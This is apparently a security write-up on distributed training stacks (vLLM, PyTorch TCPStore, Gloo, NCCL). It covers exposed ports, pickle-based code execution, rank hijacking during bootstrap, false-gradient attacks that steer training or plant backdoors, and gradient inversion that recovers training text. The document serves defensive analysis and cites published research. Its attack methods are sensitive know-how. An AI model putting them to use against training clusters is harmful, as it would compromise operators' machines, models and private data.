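vLLM's fix, released in version 0.8.5, was to open the port itself. A program uses a network port through a socket, and the operating system identifies each open socket by a number called a file descriptor. TCPStore accepts such a number in an argument named master_listen_fd. In vLLM's code, rank 0 now creates a socket, binds it to the configured address, starts listening, and hands it to PyTorch, which uses it instead of opening its own. With the two addresses in the earlier example, a connection to 192.168.7.5 would now fail because nothing is listening there.

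PyTorch had added the argument for a different purpose. A program that needed any free port used to ask the operating system for one, close it, and then start a TCPStore on the same port. Another program could take the port in between, and the job would fail to start. Passing TCPStore a socket that is already open prevents this. The comment on the argument in PyTorch's code mentions only this problem, so control over the bind address seems to have been a side effect.

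For about four releases, the workaround was documented to work only with PyTorch's older store server, which is much slower in very large jobs. In version 2.4, PyTorch switched its default to a new server built on libuv, a library for handling many connections at once. In Wu's test with 98,304 ranks, the old server had not connected all the clients after more than 30 minutes, while the new one finished in 100 seconds. But the new server could not take over an existing socket, so a program that supplied one got an error unless it also set use_libuv=False, which brought back the old server.

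An application could therefore use the faster server or choose the server's bind address, but not both. vLLM lost little by giving up the faster server, since its groups are far smaller than the jobs in Wu's test. The workaround's dependence on the old server was a greater risk, because Wu also announced a long-term plan to deprecate that server.

Current PyTorch no longer has this conflict, as the release notes for version 2.8.0 list support for master_listen_fd in the libuv server. Wu's tutorial could easily mislead readers on this point, because PyTorch last updated it in July 2024 and was still publishing it alongside version 2.12. The notes list no change to the default, so the store should still listen on every interface when a program doesn't supply a socket.

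In June 2026, vLLM still turned libuv off in the code it had fixed, with the comment "for now" and a link to the PyTorch change that has since solved the problem. Another function in the same file passes a pre-bound socket with libuv on, which works only because of that change. The old setting seems unnecessary with PyTorch 2.8 or later. It also keeps these groups on the single-threaded server, which one unfinished message can probably block.

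Training scripts can use the same technique, because PyTorch lets a script bind the socket first, create its own store on it, and pass that store to init_process_group, the call that sets up communication between the workers. This doesn't change the stores that torchrun's agents open before the script starts. A script that runs without torchrun can also avoid the port by having its processes exchange addresses through a file on a shared file system.

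### StatelessProcessGroup

vLLM fixed the flaw in StatelessProcessGroup, a class that PyNcclPipe used for its control messages. vLLM wrote the class to get around a limit in PyTorch. Once processes A and B have called init_process_group to form a group, they can't use the same call to form a larger one with C and D. StatelessProcessGroup lets processes form any number of separate groups, each with a TCPStore as its message channel.

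vLLM's instructions are to use the class only for metadata and to move large data through NCCL. Nearly everything it does send is a pickle. Its functions for sending, broadcasting and gathering objects all pickle them, and so do its functions for tensors. An ordinary PyTorch all-reduce moves raw numbers, but in the all-reduce of this class, every rank unpickles a tensor from each of the others. Even the barrier begins with rank 0 broadcasting a pickled name for it.

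An attacker who can write to the store can therefore attack every process in the group, even though only rank 0 has an open port. The other processes fetch the malicious pickle over connections they opened to rank 0, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections to their machines would not stop the attack. An attacker can also read messages in the store until the sender deletes them, which happens only when they are more than an hour old and the sender sends something new.

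The fix seems to have come before vLLM's developers realized how important it was. Bryant, in *[Security] Document StatelessProcessGroup security concerns*, a proposed change to vLLM's code, described the fix as an improvement that proved "quite important" on closer inspection, since pickles in the store would let an attacker run code on a vLLM host. In the description of the function that creates a group, Bryant added a warning to choose an address on a secure network, ideally a completely isolated one, because an attacker who can reach the group could run code on the system.

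Bryant also changed two of vLLM's tests. They had used the machine's main network address, so anyone running them was briefly open to attack from the network. The tests now use 127.0.0.1, which protects against this only because of the earlier fix.

In vLLM's documentation from late November 2026, the description of the function that creates a group explains why the function exists but does not mention the danger of an exposed address, although programmers would look for that warning there. The general security guide tells operators to put all the machines of a vLLM cluster on an isolated network, but a programmer who uses the class in another project may never read that guide.

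Other projects do use it, including for training. In a common reinforcement-learning arrangement, vLLM generates answers while separate processes train the model and regularly send vLLM the new parameters. The documentation for *stateless_init_process_group*, a function in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library TorchRL, recommends connecting the two sides with a StatelessProcessGroup. The function's default address is "localhost". Bryant put similar warnings into vLLM's examples of this arrangement.

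These uses suggest that the advisory's scope was too narrow. vLLM stated that the flaw affected only PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine, but before version 0.8.5 any program that created a StatelessProcessGroup got the same exposed store and unpickling. A team that used the class for training but never used PyNcclPipe could have read the advisory and wrongly concluded that its systems were safe.

PyTorch may eventually make vLLM's StatelessProcessGroup class less necessary. PyTorch 2.14 can reconfigure an existing process group in place, which is close to what vLLM needed, but vLLM's November documentation still includes the class.

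### How a table of addresses becomes a route to code execution

The server treats all values alike, so the harm a stranger can do by writing to the store depends on how the other processes use the values they read.

| Value in the store | What the reading process does with it | What a stranger can achieve by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Compares it with the number of workers | Release workers too early, or stall them |
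| Address | Connects to it | Stall a worker, or direct it to another machine |
| Pickled object | Unpickles it | Run code in every process that reads it |

An application can move from the first two rows to the third without any change to PyTorch, the port or the firewall rules. A developer who needs to send a small Python object can pickle it in one line and put it in the store that is already running. Everyone who could previously disrupt the job can then take over its machines. PyTorch's c10d rendezvous also keeps the agents' list of participants as a pickle. PyTorch 2.8 added queues to TCPStore, which make it more convenient for passing messages and may lead more developers to put objects in it.

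An attacker outside the private network could run code in vLLM only because the store was open to outside connections and the receiver unpickled the data it read from the store. The fix addressed the network exposure, but as of June 2026, StatelessProcessGroup still used Python's unrestricted pickle reader. An attacker on the private network, such as another user's compromised program, could therefore attack a fixed version in the same way. The fix also does not protect an operator who sets the address to 0.0.0.0, as in the published demonstration, because vLLM then binds the socket to every interface.

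vLLM also has stores that the fix doesn't cover. The function that leaves libuv on uses PyTorch's normal start-up when its caller doesn't supply a socket, and PyTorch then opens the port on every interface as before. vLLM's security guide acknowledges this for its use of PyTorch's distributed features in general. It advises operators to block all incoming connections except those to the port that serves users' requests, and to open the internal ports only to trusted machines.

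## Gloo, and what a hostile member of a collective can do

After workers find each other through the TCPStore, those training on CPUs normally exchange data through Gloo, Meta's open-source library of collectives. Many GPU jobs also have Gloo connections, because PyTorch can set up both Gloo and NCCL when a script doesn't name a backend. It then uses Gloo for tensors in CPU memory.

In an ordinary collective, the count and type of the incoming numbers are already set on the receiver, which only adds or copies them. A hostile peer therefore can't make the receiver run code unless Gloo has a memory bug.

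### How two workers connect

Each worker opens one listening socket for all its peers and uses sequence numbers to tell their connections apart. In a source file from Facebook, a Gloo address consists of the listening socket's network address and one such number. When worker 3 connects to worker 7, it first sends the number that worker 7 has set aside for it. According to comments in Gloo's code, the listening side uses the number to find the right pair of workers and keeps connections it can't match yet. Such connections can occur when a peer connects before the other side is ready.

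The address has no field for a key or password, so a connecting process seems to need only the sequence number. Anyone who can read the store can find that number, and it is easy to guess because it is a running count. An outsider who connects with the right number during start-up could probably take a worker's place on that connection. Gloo keeps early connections, so the outsider wouldn't need exact timing. A careless attempt would stall the job, since the displaced worker would wait for data that never comes. After start-up, every place is taken, and an outsider's connection should receive nothing.

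Operators can tell Gloo which network interface to use, but they should check that its traffic goes there. In the PyTorch forum thread *Strange behaviour of GLOO tcp transport*, a user whose machine had two interfaces selected one, eno2, and found Gloo's traffic on the other. Both interfaces had addresses beginning with 10.1.3, so the operating system may have treated either one as a suitable route to the master.

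### False gradients

With N workers, the averaged gradient is

ḡ = (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_N₋₁) / N

Suppose four workers hold the gradients 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for one parameter. The mean is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. If the parameter is 1.0 and the step size is 0.1, every worker lowers it by 0.1 × 0.2, to 0.98. If the last worker sends −1.4 instead of 0.2, the sum becomes −0.8 and the mean −0.2, so every worker raises the parameter to 1.02 instead of lowering it.

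An attacker can reach any other mean in the same way. If the honest gradients add up to S and the attacker wants the mean m, the false gradient is N × m − S. The false gradient has to be larger in a larger job, but the addition itself sets no limit on its size except the range of the number format.

Many training scripts clip gradients, shrinking the averaged gradient when its overall size exceeds a threshold. Clipping would not catch the example, because −0.2 is no larger in magnitude than 0.2. If the attacker sends enormous values, clipping keeps the step small, but those values determine its direction, and the honest workers' gradients contribute almost nothing.

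Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* that one hostile worker can force any result under every rule that combines the workers' gradients in a weighted sum. They also trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and spam, using three examples per worker at each step. When a third of the workers sent random noise, training did not converge with plain averaging, but it did with their own rule, Krum, which picks the one gradient closest to most of the others.

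The networks were tiny by current standards, but the proof doesn't depend on model size, so it also applies to language models. Krum is harder to apply because it has to compare the workers' individual gradients, and an ordinary all-reduce never collects those in one place.

Rules of this kind also miss careful attackers. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg kept the false gradients within the normal spread between workers, and several defences accepted them. With 20% of the workers corrupt, accuracy fell by 50% for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The same share was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to inputs of the attacker's choice, without reducing the model's accuracy on other inputs.

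An early result for text comes from federated learning, in which participants train on their own private data and a server averages their updates. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020) scaled up the attacker's update so it survived the averaging, much as in the formula above. They trained a word-prediction model with 80,000 participants, and compromising eight of them was enough to make the backdoor work half the time. An attacker who could only poison training data needed 400 compromised participants to do the same. The model was small, and this ratio may not hold for a large language model.

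Most evidence from larger language models involves accidental errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines whose hardware sometimes miscalculated without reporting an error. The gradient errors were mostly small, but the models still ended up with different parameters, and in some cases the training loss spiked. Because nobody chose these errors, they are a poor guide to how much a deliberate attacker could achieve. They do suggest that an operator might not notice a small false gradient, since the faulty machines didn't report their errors either.

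### Partial sums in a ring

Gloo's standard all-reduce passes data around a ring, so each worker communicates only with its two neighbours. With four workers, each splits its gradient into four pieces. A partial sum for each piece travels from worker to worker, and each worker adds its own values to it. The sums start at different workers so that all the connections are in use at once. When the sums are complete, they go around the ring so that every worker gets all of them.

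Take the piece that contains the parameter from the example and starts at rank 0:

| Step | What the worker passes on, if honest | If rank 1 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 starts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rank 1 adds 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| Rank 2 adds 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Rank 3 adds 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Rank 1 has reversed the step without tampering with any other machine. Changing a partial sum has the same effect on the total as falsifying one's own gradient, so the ring gives the attacker no extra power at this stage. It does give the attacker information, and how much depends on the rank. An attacker at rank 3 sees the 0.6 before adding anything and can hit the target exactly, whereas an attacker at rank 1 has to guess what ranks 2 and 3 will add.

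The second trip around the ring is more dangerous in one respect, because a worker can send its neighbour a different total from the one it received. Suppose rank 3 passes the correct 0.8 to rank 0, and rank 0 passes −0.8 to rank 1, which forwards it to rank 2. Ranks 0 and 3 now lower the parameter, and ranks 1 and 2 raise it. Nothing in the job resynchronises the copies of the model afterwards, so they diverge. In many jobs only rank 0 saves the model, so an attacker just before rank 0 in the ring could corrupt the saved copy more than the others.

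A hostile worker can also stall the job by sending nothing. Its neighbour can't pass on a partial sum that hasn't arrived, so within a few steps all the workers are waiting. Gloo's 30-minute timeout eventually ends the job, but a worker that answers after 29 minutes each time would probably never trigger it. PyTorch offers a barrier for Gloo that reports which ranks failed to arrive in time. This helps find a crashed worker, but a hostile one can pass the barrier promptly and then stall the next all-reduce.

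### Training data from gradients

Reading gradients can be harmful too, because a gradient depends on the examples that produced it. The simplest case is a layer that computes y = Wx + b from an input x. For a single example, the gradient of row i of W equals the gradient of bᵢ multiplied by x, so dividing the row's gradient by bᵢ's gradient gives the input. If the gradient of bᵢ is 0.5 and the row's gradient is (0.1, 0.4), then x was (0.2, 0.8). With several examples in the batch, the division gives a weighted blend of their inputs.

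In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) attacked deeper networks by starting with random noise and adjusting it until its gradient matched the observed one. They recovered small images from batches of up to eight with ResNet-56, an image classifier in which they replaced some components with smoother ones. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) extended this to ResNet-50 and photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and recovered some images in recognizable form from batches of 8 to 48.

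Some of these results depended on generous assumptions. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that strong attacks on images assumed the attacker knew the labels and certain statistics of the private batch. Reconstructions were much worse without this information.

Text is in some ways an easier target than images, because an attacker can test each possible token (a word or part of a word) instead of searching through every possible image. *DAGER* (2024), by Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, uses this to recover whole batches exactly. The gradient of a layer's weights is a combination of the layer's inputs. If the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has input dimensions, those inputs span only part of the available space. Tokens from the batch lie in that part and other tokens almost certainly don't, so the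 attacker can check candidates one at a time. *DAGER* recovered batches of up to 128 short texts almost perfectly, on models including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Because of the condition on the number of tokens, this result doesn't simply carry over to training large language models from scratch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, describes a configuration for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model in which each copy of the model processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The total, 131,072 tokens, is eight times the model's width of 16,384. A gradient summed over all of them fills the whole space, so every candidate passes the test. Fine-tuning on a few short texts per worker falls well within the limit. A large job that exchanged its gradients after every sequence would too, since 8,192 is less than 16,384.

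The attacker also needs one worker's gradient, but an all-reduce delivers a sum. In a ring, the first piece each worker sends contains only its own numbers, so with four workers, the next worker sees a quarter of that worker's gradient. An on-path attacker who can watch both of a worker's connections can get all of it by subtracting what the worker received for each piece from what it passed on. In the table above, rank 2 received 0.3 and passed on 0.6, so its gradient was 0.3.

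A hostile member seldom needs to reconstruct training data, because the workers of a job usually read the same data from the same storage. Reconstruction matters more for on-path attackers, and in jobs where several organizations train together but do not want to share their data. In those jobs a member might also attack actively. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which a malicious server sends out altered parameters that make a language model's gradients reveal the text, even with long sequences and several users. The attack assumes a central server, which a ring does not have. However, a worker that falsifies the totals it forwards gains some control over its neighbours' parameters, so a version for rings seems possible.

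### Object collectives bring code execution back

Everything so far assumes that the workers exchange plain numbers. Object collectives, such as broadcast_object_list, send pickles over the same connections. The function determines which workers are at risk:

| Function | Who supplies the pickle | Who unpickles it |
|---|---|---|
| broadcast_object_list | The source rank | All the other ranks |
| scatter_object_list | The source rank | Every rank, its own part |
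| gather_object | Every rank | The destination rank |
| all_gather_object | Every rank | Every rank |

In a single all_gather_object operation, one hostile worker can run code in all the others. A hostile worker can also tamper with a broadcast, even though only the source supplies an object, because Gloo sends the broadcast down a tree and workers in the middle can replace the pickle they forward. An on-path attacker can do the same on any unencrypted connection.

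An operator may not know that a job uses these functions. PyTorch's own checkpointing code calls them so that the workers can agree on who saves which part of the model. A job can therefore exchange only numbers for hours and then unpickle data from its peers when it saves a checkpoint. If a job uses both Gloo and NCCL, PyTorch sends objects through Gloo by default because they are already in ordinary memory. The gradients may then travel through NCCL and the pickles through Gloo, so an operator who protects only NCCL leaves the more dangerous traffic exposed.

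Since PyTorch 2.14, object collectives have supported a stricter pickle reader that limits what a pickle can call but doesn't check who sent the object. The receiver also allocates memory for the object based on a length the sender provides, so a hostile worker could probably still crash the receiver by sending an enormous length.

### Gloo's TLS transport

Gloo can run its connections over TLS, for numbers and pickles alike. In version 2.6, PyTorch's *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp* reads the type of connection from the environment variable GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT. If the variable is missing, a Linux machine uses plain TCP. The value TCP_TLS selects TLS, and four more variables tell each worker where to find its files. Their names all begin with GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT_TCP_TLS:

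| Ending of the name | What the operator supplies |
|---|---|
| \_PKEY | The worker's private key |
| \_CERT | The worker's certificate |
| \_CA_FILE | A file with the certificates of the authorities that the worker trusts |
| \_CA_PATH | A directory of such certificates |

PyTorch passes these four paths to Gloo and does no checking of its own. Every worker gets a certificate file, which suggests mutual TLS. Gloo also appears to configure OpenSSL, its encryption library, so that either side rejects a peer without a valid certificate.

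None of the variables restricts which names or ranks a certificate can represent, so any certificate from the chosen authority would probably be accepted for any rank in the job. If an operator uses the company's general certificate authority, every machine with a company certificate may be able to join. Using an authority that issues certificates only for this job avoids the problem.

Gloo's TLS covers only Gloo's own connections. The TCPStore remains open, and so do any pickles that an application keeps there. An attacker can still change a worker's address in the store, but a peer that connects to the false address should now refuse to continue because the attacker has no valid certificate. The job would then stall without exposing gradients to the attacker. A hostile member has a valid certificate, so it can still send false gradients and pickles.

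Many installations may lack this option, since PyTorch includes it only if the person compiling it turns it on. In an older version of the build instructions, the setting USE_GLOO_WITH_OPENSSL is off by default and available only on Linux. It was also off for a user who compiled version 1.10 and posted the settings in the forum thread *GLOO/NCCL connection issues [build from source]*.

Linux distributions differ in whether they build Gloo with OpenSSL. Gentoo, whose users normally compile their own packages, lets them choose. Debian's *gloo* (2025), a bug report about a failed build, lists all the build options for Debian's package. They enable support for MPI, Redis and InfiniBand but don't include OpenSSL, which suggests that the package lacks TLS. Debian fixed the build two weeks later, and its summary of the changes doesn't mention TLS either.

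PyTorch's prebuilt packages may not follow the default in the build instructions, because PyTorch can change the setting when it builds them. In *circleci*, Uriegas added OpenSSL to the machine images for PyTorch's CPU tests so that the developers could test Gloo's TLS, and compared this to an earlier change in the repository PyTorch used to build its releases. The release builds may therefore include TLS, but having OpenSSL on the build machines doesn't prove it.

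An operator can check whether a PyTorch build supports TCP_TLS by requesting it in a short trial run. If the build lacks it, PyTorch stops with the error "unsupported gloo device" instead of falling back to plain TCP, so an operator who has set the variable correctly on every worker will not end up with an unencrypted Gloo connection by accident.

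## NCCL, from an open bootstrap to optional encryption

Jobs that train on NVIDIA GPUs normally exchange gradients through NCCL rather than Gloo. Like Gloo, NCCL only adds and copies numbers, but it has more ways of moving them. Depending on the hardware, it sends data over ordinary TCP connections, over RDMA, or directly between GPUs, and some of these routes are easier for an outsider to reach than others.

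NCCL does not encrypt its network traffic by default. NVIDIA's documentation for version 2.32 describes optional protection with a pre-shared key, which covers only NCCL's TCP connections.

### How the ranks find each other

NCCL does not launch processes. NVIDIA leaves it to the application to start the ranks and to carry the first message between them. That message is the unique ID, and NVIDIA calls the start-up procedure built around it the bootstrap:

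1. One rank, usually rank 0, calls ncclGetUniqueId. NCCL opens a TCP socket on that machine, starts a thread to answer it, and returns an ID that holds the socket's address and a 64-bit "magic" number.
2. The application copies the ID to every other rank.
3. Each rank passes the ID to ncclCommInitRank, connects to the address in it and sends the magic number. Rank 0's thread collects the ranks' own addresses and tells each rank where to find a neighbour.
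4. The ranks connect to each other over TCP, share details of their GPUs and network cards, and choose a fast route between each pair.

The result is a communicator, a group of ranks that can run collectives together. A job may create several.

NCCL does not control how the ID is sent in step 2. *Creating a Communicator*, from the manual for AMD's version of NCCL, allows any communication system that runs on the CPU. NVIDIA's example uses MPI, a message-passing standard from scientific computing. In PyTorch, rank 0 writes the ID to the job's TCPStore, and the other ranks read it from there.

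An attacker who can reach the store can therefore read the ID and connect to rank 0 while posing as another worker. During start-up, the attacker could probably claim a worker's rank or, more easily, make start-up fail, because the real worker's rank would already be taken when it tried to connect. An attacker who overwrites the ID before the other workers have read it can redirect them to another machine.

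Start-up is the best time for such an attack, but later attacks are possible. Since version 2.22, NCCL by default opens a data connection only when a collective needs it, so ranks may still be connecting well after the bootstrap. Each time an application adds ranks to an existing communicator, an outsider also gets another chance to join. In the procedure that NVIDIA's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions* describes, one rank creates a new ID, which works for a single expansion, and the application sends it to the new ranks.

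### How NCCL picks a network

If the operator doesn't name a network interface, NCCL chooses based on interface names. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, it prefers names that begin with "ib", which normally belong to InfiniBand cards. It avoids the loopback interface (127.0.0.1) and Docker's virtual interfaces unless the machine has no others. *Initialization and Generation of ncclUniqueId*, a walkthrough of an older version of NCCL's source code, shows that rank 0 then used the first interface left on its list.

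NCCL applies these rules without checking who else can reach the network. The machine in the TCPStore example has the address 10.0.0.5 on a private training network and 192.168.7.5 on the office network. If its interfaces are called ens1f0 and eno1, neither name begins with "ib", and NCCL may use whichever the operating system lists first. If that is the office interface, the bootstrap runs over the office network.

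NCCL handles the chosen address more carefully than TCPStore does. In the older code, it binds the bootstrap socket to the selected interface's address and lets the operating system pick the port. Suppose a machine has the addresses 10.0.0.5 and 192.168.7.5, and NCCL selects the first. A laptop on the office network can't connect to the bootstrap socket at 192.168.7.5, but a TCPStore on the same machine would accept the connection.

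Operators can choose the interface with NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME, but the setting is easy to get wrong because NCCL treats each entry as a prefix. The value "en" would match both interfaces in the example, and NCCL may use both. To select only the training network, the operator has to write "=ens1f0", with the equals sign.

Excluding interfaces is riskier than naming one. The value "^docker" excludes Docker's interfaces and allows all the others, including the office network. It also turns off automatic selection, so NCCL no longer favors InfiniBand.

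Recent versions of NCCL should return an error when the value is incorrect, since NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.24.3* lists a fix for this. A valid value that selects the wrong network won't trigger the error.

Administrators can set the interface for a whole machine in /etc/nccl.conf. In RCCL, AMD's version of NCCL, this setting is only a default. According to AMD's *Environment Variables*, RCCL reads the user's configuration file first and doesn't let the administrator's file overwrite the values set there.

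### What the magic number prevents

NVIDIA's engineers had accidents in mind when they gave NCCL its magic numbers. Suppose a worker of job A crashes and the operating system gives its port to a worker of job B on the same machine. Job A's other workers may still be trying to connect. After a failed attempt, NCCL retries up to 34 times by default and waits a tenth of a second longer each time, which adds up to

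0.1 + 0.2 + … + 3.4 = 59.5 seconds

One of these attempts could reach job B. If the two jobs use different magic numbers, job B's worker can detect that the connection doesn't belong to its job and drop it.

The older code that *Initialization and Generation of ncclUniqueId* describes had no such number in the unique ID, which consisted of an IP address and a port. Current versions use two kinds of magic number:

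| Magic number | Connections that use it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The one in the unique ID | Bootstrap | Separate for each communicator |
| NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC | TCP data transport, and the sockets that set up InfiniBand connections | The same built-in value in every job, unless the operator sets another |

NCCL appears to draw the number in the unique ID at random. If so, an outsider who can reach the port but can't see the ID or the traffic would have to guess among 2⁶⁴ possible values, which would take about 290,000 years on average at a million guesses a second. TCPStore's check is much weaker because every job uses the same published number.

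A probable exception occurs when operators bypass the normal exchange of IDs by giving every process the same address and port in the variable NCCL_COMM_ID. AMD describes the magic number as separate for each communicator in this case too. But the variable doesn't include a shared random number, so the processes must get the magic number some other way, most likely from a constant in the code.

NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC offers less protection against an attacker. Its default is a constant in an open-source library. For jobs run under Slurm, a widely used cluster scheduler, AMD suggests setting it to the job's number. This keeps two jobs apart, but Slurm numbers jobs in sequence, and on many clusters every user can list them. An operator could choose a long random value instead, but if a typing error leaves NCCL unable to read the value, it falls back to the default with only a warning.

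### Why the magic number is not authentication

Even a random magic number doesn't stop an attacker who can read the traffic. Each rank sends the number unencrypted when it connects, so an attacker who sees one connection to rank 0 can send the same number in a new connection.

Anyone who can read the channel that carries the ID can also learn the number. In a PyTorch job, an outsider who can reach the TCPStore can read the number there without guessing it or monitoring network traffic.

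NCCL checks the magic number only at the start of a connection. An attacker who controls a switch can let two legitimate workers complete the check and then change the bytes that follow, and the receiver cannot use the magic number to detect the change.

To authenticate, a rank must prove that it knows a secret without revealing it. The other side typically sends a fresh random value, and the rank returns a result that only someone with the secret could have computed from it. An eavesdropper cannot reuse that result later, because the next connection uses a different random value. NCCL gained this kind of check with TLS.

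### Which routes an outsider can reach

Each of NCCL's routes is open to a different group of attackers:

| Route | What it carries | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sockets | Addresses and set-up details | Any machine that can connect over the chosen network |
| TCP data transport | Gradients, if the job doesn't use RDMA | Any machine that can connect over the chosen network |
| RDMA | Gradients between machines on most large clusters | Machines on the same RDMA network |
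| NVLink | Gradients between linked GPUs | Programs on the machines whose GPUs are linked |
| Shared memory | Gradients between GPUs in one machine | Programs on that machine |
| RAS client port | Reports on the job's health | Programs on that machine, by default |

According to *Initialization and Generation of ncclUniqueId*, NCCL first looked for a plugin, an add-on library with its own way of moving data. If it found none, it tried RDMA, and if that failed, it used TCP. Small clusters and ordinary cloud machines are therefore the most likely to send gradients over TCP.

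One logical connection may consist of many sockets. On Amazon's cloud, the default is sixteen, with eight sockets for each of two threads. All of these sockets rely on the weaker magic number, which has a built-in default.

An on-path attacker can copy or replace the gradients on these connections. Replacing them has the same effect as a hostile worker sending false gradients under Gloo. If a PyTorch job has only the NCCL backend, the attacker can also copy or replace the pickles from its object collectives.

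To use RDMA, two ranks first open a TCP connection and exchange the numbers that identify their memory and their RDMA connection. Their network cards then transfer the data. Where the hardware allows it, the cards read and write GPU memory directly, without involving the CPU. These transfers bypass the operating system's firewall, so it can't block or log them.

RDMA has its own access check, but it resembles the magic number check. A request to write into another machine's memory contains an address and a 32-bit key, both unencrypted, and the receiving card compares them and a few other numbers with its records. An attacker who can read and inject packets on the RDMA network has the information needed to forge a request. An attacker who can only inject packets has to guess the values, and the difficulty depends on how the card chooses its numbers.

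In either case, an attacker needs access to the RDMA network. A compromised web server elsewhere in the company usually has no route to it, but another tenant's machine on the same cluster may have one.

**NVLink and shared memory.** NVLink connects GPUs directly, and shared memory connects them through the machine's main memory, so an outsider on the network can't connect to either. Since version 2.21, NCCL can also use NVLink between machines on hardware that supports it. An administrator must first configure the group of machines whose GPUs may reach each other's memory.

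### The RAS service

NVIDIA added a diagnostic service called RAS ("reliability, availability and serviceability") in NCCL 2.24. It helps operators find out why a job has stopped responding. They run a tool called ncclras, which connects to one of the job's processes and gets a report on the job's state.

NVIDIA enables RAS by default but restricts its client port to localhost:28028, which it notes normally limits connections to people with access to the job's machines. This limit is reasonable on a machine that runs one job at a time. If several users share the machine, they all count as local, and the port number is the same everywhere.

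An operator can use NCCL_RAS_ADDR to move the port to an external address, for example to query all jobs from the cluster's head node. NVIDIA warns that this has security implications. An outsider who can reach the port could learn about the job's layout and condition, which would help them plan an attack on its other endpoints.

The port has also become more useful to an attacker since version 2.24. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* added diagnostic checks that a client can start through RAS. They cover the GPUs present, driver versions, memory errors, the state of NVLink, and whether all processes have the same NCCL settings. The manual for version 2.32 also has a section on RAS "control commands," so a client can apparently do more than read a report.

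RAS also maintains connections between the job's processes, separate from the client port. When the job runs on several machines, these connections cross the network even if the client port is restricted to localhost. Operators who don't use RAS can turn it off by setting NCCL_RAS_ENABLE to 0.

### TLS in version 2.32

The encryption option almost certainly arrived with version 2.32, since NVIDIA's manual for that version lists the function ncclSetEncryption and includes instructions for TLS. The release notes for 2.31.2 mention neither, and the manual for 2.30.3 has no encryption type. The option is also newer than the adjustable magic number, since an earlier edition of the manual lists NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC but not ncclSetEncryption.

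NCCL supports TLS only if it is compiled with TLS_BACKEND set to OPENSSL3. The build then requires OpenSSL 3 and stops if it is missing. The setting is empty by default, which produces a build without TLS support. An operator who installs a prebuilt package needs to find out whether it was built with TLS.

The application then has to call ncclSetEncryption with the same pre-shared key in every process. It must do this before rank 0 creates the unique ID, because creating the ID opens the first socket. One call covers all the communicators that a process creates.

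When two ranks connect, they use TLS 1.3 to prove to each other that they know the pre-shared key, without sending it. This makes the unique ID much less sensitive, because an outsider who reads it from the TCPStore still can't join without the key. If an attacker overwrites the ID to send the workers to a false address, they will stop when the machine there fails to prove that it knows the key. The attacker can still keep the job from starting.

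#### Choosing the key

NVIDIA's *Types* defines the key as a string that ends with a zero byte. The 32-byte minimum applies only to length, so a key can meet it and still be easy to guess. One example is "training-job-key-for-our-cluster", which has exactly 32 characters. NVIDIA asks for a "high-entropy" key, meaning one that is hard to guess, but a program can't reliably tell whether a given string is random.

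A guessable key is a serious weakness because an attacker who records the opening messages of a single connection can test guesses against them offline, as fast as the hardware permits.

Random bytes can cause a different problem. NCCL takes the first zero byte as the end of the key, and about 12% of random 32-byte sequences contain one:

1 − (255/256)³² ≈ 0.118

NCCL would then read a key that is too short and should reject it. Writing the random bytes as text avoids this. For example, 32 random bytes become 64 hexadecimal characters, none of which is a zero byte.

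The application must keep the same key until the job ends. NVIDIA doesn't support changing it while connections are active, because processes with different keys might be unable to reconnect. Someone who steals the key on the first day of a three-week training run can therefore try to join at any point until the run ends.

With the stolen key alone, the thief probably could not decrypt recordings of earlier traffic. TLS 1.3 can combine a pre-shared key with a temporary secret that both sides discard afterwards, and decryption then requires both. OpenSSL does this by default, so NCCL probably does too.

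#### Errors instead of plain text

If an application requests encryption and NCCL can't provide it, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing in plain text, as Gloo does. This happens if NCCL lacks TLS support, can't load a compatible version of OpenSSL, or receives an invalid key.

A process must call ncclSetEncryption to turn on encryption. If no process does, the job runs unencrypted, as it always has. If only some do, their connections to the others should fail, because one side expects TLS and the other doesn't use it. Forgetting the call in a single worker would therefore probably stop the job from starting rather than leave that worker's connections unencrypted.

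### Where the encryption stops

NCCL's optional encryption covers only connections that go through its own TCP socket layer, including the bootstrap, the TCP data transport and other NCCL services. It also appears to cover the RAS connections between processes, since NVIDIA warns against changing the encryption key while they are active. It does not cover RDMA, NVLink, shared memory or other direct transfers by the GPU.

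If the example job, with two machines of eight GPUs each, ran on a typical large cluster, gradients would travel over NVLink within each machine and over RDMA between the two. With encryption on, TLS would protect the addresses and set-up details sent at the start, and probably the values used to set up each RDMA connection, but the gradients would still cross the network unencrypted.

Nothing in NVIDIA's description suggests that the operator would get an error. The documented errors concern the build, the OpenSSL library and the key, and this job has no problem with any of them. An operator who sees the job start successfully could reasonably but wrongly conclude that all of it is encrypted.

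Operators can extend TLS to traffic between machines by setting NCCL_IB_DISABLE to 1, which makes NCCL use TCP instead of its built-in RDMA transport, but they would lose the speed of RDMA. NCCL already uses TCP on machines without RDMA hardware, so small clusters can get the most complete protection from TLS.

Network plugins with their own transport are another gap, because they bypass NCCL's sockets and therefore its encryption. NCCL loads a network plugin if it finds one under the standard file name, even if the operator never asked for one. Setting NCCL_NET to "Socket" makes NCCL use its own TCP transport regardless of what else is installed.

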